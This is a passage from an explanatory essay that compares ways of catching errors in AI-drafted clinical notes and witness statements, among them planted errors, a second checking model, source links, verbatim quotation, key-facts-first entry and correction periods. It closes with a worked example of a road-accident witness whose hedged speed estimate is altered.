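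Better software can fail to reduce the number of faulty notes in the record if doctors check its drafts less carefully. Suppose an update halves the number of faulty drafts to 26 or 27 per 1,000, but doctors who used to catch 60% of them now catch only 20%. About 21 faulty notes per 1,000 still get through, the same as before the update.

Omissions limit what careful reading can achieve. If 20 of the 53 errors were omissions that nobody could detect from the page, a doctor who caught 90% of the rest would still sign about 23 faulty notes, compared with about five if she could catch 90% of all 53. To get below 20, a hospital has to give the doctor something to check the draft against.

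### Planted errors

Bala (2026) points out in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?* that an AI scribe that was wrong half the time would keep a doctor alert. Planted errors are meant to restore some of that alertness. The software puts a false detail in the draft, and the signer can't finish until she removes it. Utah's failed 2026 bill on police AI mentioned this safeguard.

Planting errors also lets an employer estimate what share of errors a reviewer catches, which is otherwise hard to measure. If a doctor removes 18 of 20 planted errors, she catches about 90% of errors of that kind. But that rate is a poor guide to how many real errors she catches unless the planted ones are equally hard to spot. An officer who learns that each draft contains one absurd sentence may look for that sentence, delete it and stop reading.

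Believable errors would be a better test but more dangerous. A wrong dose planted in a clinical note could harm a patient if the software let the note through by mistake. In a police report, a planted error could confuse a lawyer who later obtained the first draft, so the agency would have to label it.

The software could also test whether signers catch omissions by removing a sentence from its own draft and checking whether they ask for it back. However, this would only measure attention to details the software had included in the draft, and the worst omissions are details it never included.

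### A second model as checker

Another AI model can check each sentence of the draft for support in the transcript, which can reveal fabrications and alterations. It can then check whether the draft includes each important statement from the transcript, which can reveal omissions. A human reviewer could do the same, but it would take most of the time the scribe had saved.

Fox and colleagues used AI models in much this way to audit scribes, and clinicians upheld nearly all the sampled errors. This is strong evidence that such a process can produce reliable warnings, but the sample can't show how many errors the models missed. The results also depended heavily on how strict the instructions were.

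Too many false alarms would make the checker useless. Suppose it flags 90% of the 53 faulty drafts but also 10% of the other 947. The doctor gets about 140 warnings, of which only a third point to a serious error. After a few weeks she may dismiss them without reading. A checker that marked the exact sentence and showed the matching part of the transcript would let her judge each warning in a few seconds.

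The checker also inherits the mistakes in its source. If speech recognition drops a "no" from the transcript, even a perfect comparison with the transcript won't restore it. A checker that uses a model from the same family as the scribe's may make the same mistakes, such as treating "maybe" as padding. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro note that vendors may update or retrain a scribe's model, so an earlier test of the checker may not apply to the product a clinic uses now.

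### Quotations, links and visible changes

The software could quote the few statements that matter most, such as a threat, a refusal or an estimate of speed, instead of paraphrasing them. An ordinary program with no AI can then check that the quoted words appear in the transcript, which makes invented quotations very easy to catch. The record becomes longer and less tidy, and the software still selects what to quote and where each quotation ends. A quotation will also repeat any transcription errors in the quoted words.

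Linking each sentence in the draft to the part of the transcript or recording it came from takes up less room, and lets a doubtful reader check it in moments. The Home Office's summaries of asylum interviews had no such links. Links help readers catch fabrications, because an invented sentence should lead nowhere or to something irrelevant, but they don't show what the draft left out. They also stop working if someone deletes the recording, which California's law on AI police reports does not prevent.

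The main weakness of links is that people have to open them. A reader who trusts a sentence has no reason to open its source, and AI errors tend to look trustworthy. A product could require the signer to open the links for doses, diagnoses or accusations, but she might open them without listening.

When someone asks AI to edit a text she wrote, the software can show every change. EFF points out that even free word processors can do this. Tracked changes would suit someone like Jason Godwin, who said he had used ChatGPT only to tidy his statement. He could have accepted or rejected each change, and the judge could have seen the result.

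The display works less well if the software makes a hundred small changes and one of them reverses the meaning. Designers could put changes to numbers, names, negatives and words such as "maybe" at the top of the list. In a summary of a conversation, almost every sentence is new, so the signer has no earlier version to compare it with. Comparing the AI's draft with the signed text would still show a lawyer what the signer corrected, but not the errors she left in.

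### Signing the recording

A witness could instead sign the recording, or a transcript of it, and leave the summary unsigned. The summary would be an index, with timestamps for finding each passage. Anyone who needed her evidence would rely on her own words. Suspects in England did something similar in the 1980s when they signed the label on a sealed interview tape.

USCIRF recommended that border officers video every interview, that supervisors review a sample, and that the written form carry a prominent notice that it was not a verbatim transcript. Such a notice might have made the judges in *Ramsameachire* more cautious. It would be easy to add, and AI summaries could carry one too.

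This design prevents the AI's wording from becoming the witness's evidence, but people may still rely on the summary because listening to the recording takes as long as the interview did. After police in England began taping interviews, lawyers often read only the police summary. If a prosecutor decides on a charge from an index that leaves out the witness's doubts, the accurate recording helps only if someone plays it. A transcript is quicker to use but contains mistakes, and neither the recording nor the transcript shows what the witness pointed at.

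It suits witness interviews better than medical appointments. A doctor needs a short note that a colleague can read in an emergency, and many patients would object if a clinic kept the conversation permanently.

### Key facts before the draft

A signer can also write down a few key facts before she sees the draft. A doctor might enter the diagnosis, any new medicine and its dose, and the next steps. The software then compares her answers with its draft and highlights any differences, so she doesn't have to spot an error in fluent prose on her own.

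The ballot experiment in Michigan gives some indirect support, since voters with a list of candidates were much more likely to report the machine's error. A doctor's short list would help in a similar way, though checking a dose or a diagnosis takes more interpretation than checking a candidate's name.

Writing the list might also restore some of the clinical reasoning that a doctor skips when AI writes the note. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro suggest redesigning scribes to bring doctors back into the "document-and-reason loop". They mention a Korean drafting tool, Y-KNOT, whose drafts experts mostly rated well. But the experts judged that about one in six of its assessments for patients awaiting anaesthesia had a negative effect on clinical decisions.

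At 30 seconds a visit, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend ten minutes on key facts, when the average scribe user saves only about 16 minutes of documentation. A clinic might therefore ask for key facts only when the doctor changes a medicine or makes a new diagnosis.

Questions for witnesses have to be open, such as "What did you notice about the car?", because "Was he going about forty?" would suggest a speed. If a witness answers before seeing the draft, her account can't copy its wording, which should satisfy people who want evidence in the witness's own words. The design misses anything the questions don't cover, and it can't correct a signer who misremembers.

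### A period for correction

A clinic or police force could treat the record as provisional for a week and send a copy to the person whose words it reports. She may be the only one who knows certain details, such as that the pine needles were in her yard. People who checked altered statements caught far fewer changes after a month than within two days, so the copy should reach her quickly.

Waiting is not always possible. A court may need the statement for a bail hearing that afternoon, and the next doctor may need the note within the hour. A period for correction would be almost no use to a traveller whom US border officers had already put on a plane.

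Errors also spread during the correction period. Sorin and Klang describe how a wrong dose can pass into the next medication list, and referrals, billing codes and other AI tools can pick up material from a signed note. Correcting the original note does not correct those copies. A clinic that offers a correction period therefore needs to know where each note has gone, or delay less urgent uses, such as billing, until the period ends.

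Corrections should be signed, dated and shown next to the mistake, with the old text left in place. Someone may already have acted on that text, and any change to it would invalidate a digital signature. This design also depends on people reading what they receive, and many won't, so a week without complaints doesn't show that the record is accurate.

### What has been tried on AI drafts

The second-model check has the most direct support, because Fox's team used one on AI-written notes. But the team was auditing finished notes, so a hospital would still need to know whether doctors respond sensibly to the check's warnings before they sign.

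Other evidence comes from text that AI did not write. Psychologists tested reading aloud and prompt review on witness statements with planted changes, and the list experiment used printed ballots. The border study shows that officials may ignore a rule about reading back, but not how many errors they would have caught by following it. The effects probably run in the same direction for AI drafts, though their size may differ.

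Five of these designs rest mostly on argument and analogy: Ontario's declaration, asking doctors for key facts first, signing the recording with an AI index, compulsory quotation, and a fixed period for correction. Visible changes, source links and planted errors are easy to build, so a buyer can reasonably ask a vendor what share of real errors users catch with the feature on and with it off. The number of users who click "reviewed" is a poor substitute for those two figures.

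### The witness's statement under three designs

The witness to the road accident said, "I think he was maybe going forty, but I only looked up at the bang." The AI wrote that she "saw the car travelling at 40 mph". Three of the designs would treat that sentence differently.

| What the AI did | Link to the source | Verbatim quotation | Key facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped "I think" and "maybe" | She can find it if she opens the link | The quotation keeps both | Exposed if the officer asks how sure she is |
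| Added that she saw the car travelling | She can find it if she opens the link | Her own words replace the claim | Exposed if the officer asks what she saw |
| Left out that she looked up at the bang | Depends on where the clip ends | Depends on where the quotation ends | Exposed if the officer asks when she first looked |

With a link, she has to be suspicious enough to click. If the clip stops at "forty", she will hear her hesitation but not the remark about the bang. Playing a few extra seconds on each side would solve the problem here.

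With verbatim quotation, the statement might read: The witness said of the car's speed, "I think he was maybe going forty." Every quoted word is hers, so the quotation would pass an automated check against the transcript. But the statement still leaves out that she had almost no chance to judge the speed. Requiring the software to quote whole sentences would fix this example, but it would fail if she had mentioned the bang ten minutes earlier.

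If the officer asks for key facts first, he might say, "Tell me what you saw before the collision." She answers that she saw nothing, because she looked up only when she heard the bang. Her answer contradicts the draft, and the software can highlight the conflict before she signs. This is the best result of the three, but it depends on the officer knowing that the question matters.

He could combine the designs by asking first and then quoting her answers in full. If he also keeps the recording, the driver's lawyer can search it for anything he forgot to ask.
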